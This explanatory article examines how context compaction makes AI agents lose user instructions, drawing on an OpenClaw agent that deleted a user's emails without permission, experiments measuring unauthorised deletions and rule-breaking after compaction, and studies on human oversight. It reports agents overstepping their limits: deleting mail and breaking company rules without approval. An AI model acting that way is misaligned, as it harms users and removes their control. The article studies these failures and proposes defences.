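Yue's account is first-hand, but she was not sure of the whole explanation. When someone suggested that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive, she replied that she had removed all the ones she could find but might have missed one. The agent later wrote that it had violated her instruction, but her complaints were already in its context by then, so this does not show that it still had the instruction while it was deleting.

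OpenClaw's documentation describes a transcript file on the user's computer that holds both the original messages and the compaction summary. If Yue's version worked the same way, she could check whether the instruction was missing from the summary and copy it back.

Accounts differ on what happened to the emails. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent deleted her entire inbox, The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* says it deleted hundreds of emails, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete. None of them establishes whether she recovered the emails. The commands in her screenshot refer to moving messages to the trash, and mail services usually let people restore those for some weeks.

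### Repeating the failure in experiments

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the inbox task 100 times with an open model, gpt-oss-120b. The agent was supposed to suggest deletions and wait for approval. Once a conversation passed 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the software compacted it. The researchers then sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion.

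| Stage | Sessions | With unauthorised deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Before compaction | 100 | 0 |
| After, with the instruction in the summary | 25 | 2 (8%) |
| After, with the instruction missing | 75 | 28 (37%) |
| After, if the user repeats the instruction | 100 | 13 (13%) |

Losing the instruction made deletion much more likely, but keeping or repeating the instruction did not always prevent deletion. In one session, the summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails. If this happened often, some agents may have followed the new task description despite the user's reminder.

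The first row is an imperfect comparison because it covers an earlier stage of the sessions. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models the same forbidden request with and without compaction. One rule, for example, banned emails to anyone outside the company. The models never broke the rules when they had the full conversation, but broke them 30% of the time after compaction.

Chen also tested whether the length of the conversation caused the violations. One model, GLM-5.1, never broke the rule in a long conversation without compaction. It broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary left the rule out, and 0% of the time after Chen put the rule back into the same summary. Compaction raised violations of company-specific rules by 50 percentage points, but by only 6 points for requests that models often refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number.

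Shorter summaries were much less likely to keep the rule. As Chen cut the word limit from 300 to 15, the share that kept it fell from 88% to 23%.

### When people can see that options are missing

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a simulated AI system openly narrowed people's choices. The 274 participants watched ten videos from a delivery drone. In each video the drone got into trouble, for example because of bad weather, and participants had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. Depending on the group, the system left six, four, two or one of the actions selectable and greyed out the rest as unsafe. It never greyed out the correct action. In the final round every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced a failure before answering questions about responsibility.

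Participants with one selectable action felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six, and felt that they had known less and contributed less to the outcome. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between two, four and six actions. Participants with one action also decided faster and more accurately. Those with two were not detectably more accurate than those with six, although the system had removed four wrong answers for them. Participants rarely rejected every action, even when only one was selectable (about 3% of decisions).

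Participants held the developer equally responsible in all four groups. According to the abstract, the same was true of the AI system, but the detailed results include a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions.

In the experiment, the unavailable actions stayed on the screen in grey, so it does not show how people react when an option disappears without trace. The researchers did not test this, but someone who sees two buttons and does not know that there were once six would probably feel at least as responsible as the participants with two available actions. An overseer could then accept the blame for a crash even though the system had removed the only action that would have prevented it. A follow-up could hide the removed actions, remove the correct one in some rounds, and count how many participants reject the remaining options.

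The participants were also not trained overseers, and the drone was simulated. The study measured how responsible they felt, which may differ from how responsible they were.

### Whether oversight research studies the wrong person

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that research on human oversight pays too much attention to the person who operates the system. The argument has roughly four steps:

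1. Studies show that people with formal authority over a decision often defer to software.
2. Researchers respond by trying to improve the judgment of the operator, such as a judge, doctor or recruiter.
3. But software shapes a decision before the operator sees it, for instance by turning a person's need into a predicted cost.
4. Researchers should therefore also ask whether the person subject to the decision can understand it, question it and change its terms.

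Ji's larger concern is life-shaping choices, such as a career. The "illusion of opting" occurs when a person appears to have a meaningful choice but their ability to form and revise their own goals has weakened.

The drone study fits this description because it is about how overseers feel. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) fits it too. In that study, specialists checked an AI system's grading of student tests and then designed a better interface. Faas and colleagues asked what would make the work effective and satisfying for the people doing it, rather than what a student with a wrongly marked answer would need. These two studies are only examples, though, and Ji's paper is a conceptual argument that does not measure how common this focus is.

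Ji also discusses research on "recourse", which does start from the affected person. It examines what someone could change to reverse a decision, such as paying off a debt to qualify for a loan. Ji objects that this research takes the person's goal as given. The objection is fair for a student deciding on a career, but less so for a rejected job applicant, who usually knows that she wants the job.

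People affected by a hidden exclusion sometimes know about it when the operator does not. A patient reading the summary of her own hospital stay might notice at once that her allergy was missing, but an applicant removed by a filter may know no more about it than the recruiter does. Yue, who was both the operator and the person affected, could see exactly what was going wrong, but her messages did not stop the agent. Involving affected people will therefore help most when they can see the material and have a control that works.

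### Checks and the evidence for them

Keeping the source material does not alert anyone to an omission, but all the other checks depend on it. This material includes the full record, the complete conversation and a log of the passages the search returned.

A list of what the assistant did not use gives a reviewer specific items to check. In OpenClaw, users can display the length of each instruction file beside the length the model received. In VelvetShark's example, one file had 54,210 characters and the model received 20,962. A count like Metro Bank's would also reveal this shortfall. The Stanford detector lists candidate omissions in under 20 seconds, for 3 to 13 cents per summary. Clinicians confirmed more than half of the top ten candidates, but Lin and colleagues did not test whether doctors who receive the list make better decisions.

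The best-tested protection against lost instructions is to store them separately. Wang and colleagues had a small model copy each standing instruction from the user's messages into a list, which the software added to the summary. The list kept 90–95% of the instructions, and the model complied on 93–96% of test questions, up from about 54%, which is close to guessing because each question had only two possible answers. When Chen reinserted the rule after each compaction, violations fell to zero. The 13% in the inbox experiment, where the user repeated the instruction by hand, suggests that reminders may work less well in longer tasks.

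Planting known items in an assistant's input makes it possible to measure what share reaches the output. Wang and colleagues planted 15 different instructions in long conversations and found that compaction preserved 17% of them on average. A hospital could add a severe allergy to copies of 50 old records and have its assistant summarise them. If 45 summaries mention the allergy, the estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 78% to 97%. Using copies keeps false allergies out of patients' real charts. To test retrieval, a company could plant a document that answers a question but is worded differently from the question.

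The planted items should not be too easy to keep. In Wang and colleagues' tests, instructions usually survived more often if the user called them important or gave them near the end of the conversation. In one set of conversations, compaction preserved around 90% of instructions at 10,000 tokens and far fewer at 100,000, so a test on short material, like Yue's test inbox, can be misleading.

Yue had also required confirmation before any deletion, but only in a message that compaction could remove. As VelvetShark, an OpenClaw maintainer, puts it, "Prompts aren't enforcement". A more reliable design puts the requirement in the email software. The software would refuse to delete anything until the user approved a list of messages, even if the model had lost the instruction. None of the experiments described here tested this design. A user who gets 300 approval requests will probably stop reading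 them, so it makes sense to require approval only for actions that are hard to undo. Requiring approval also wouldn't help when a summary omits an allergy, because the doctor who prescribes the drug would approve the prescription herself.
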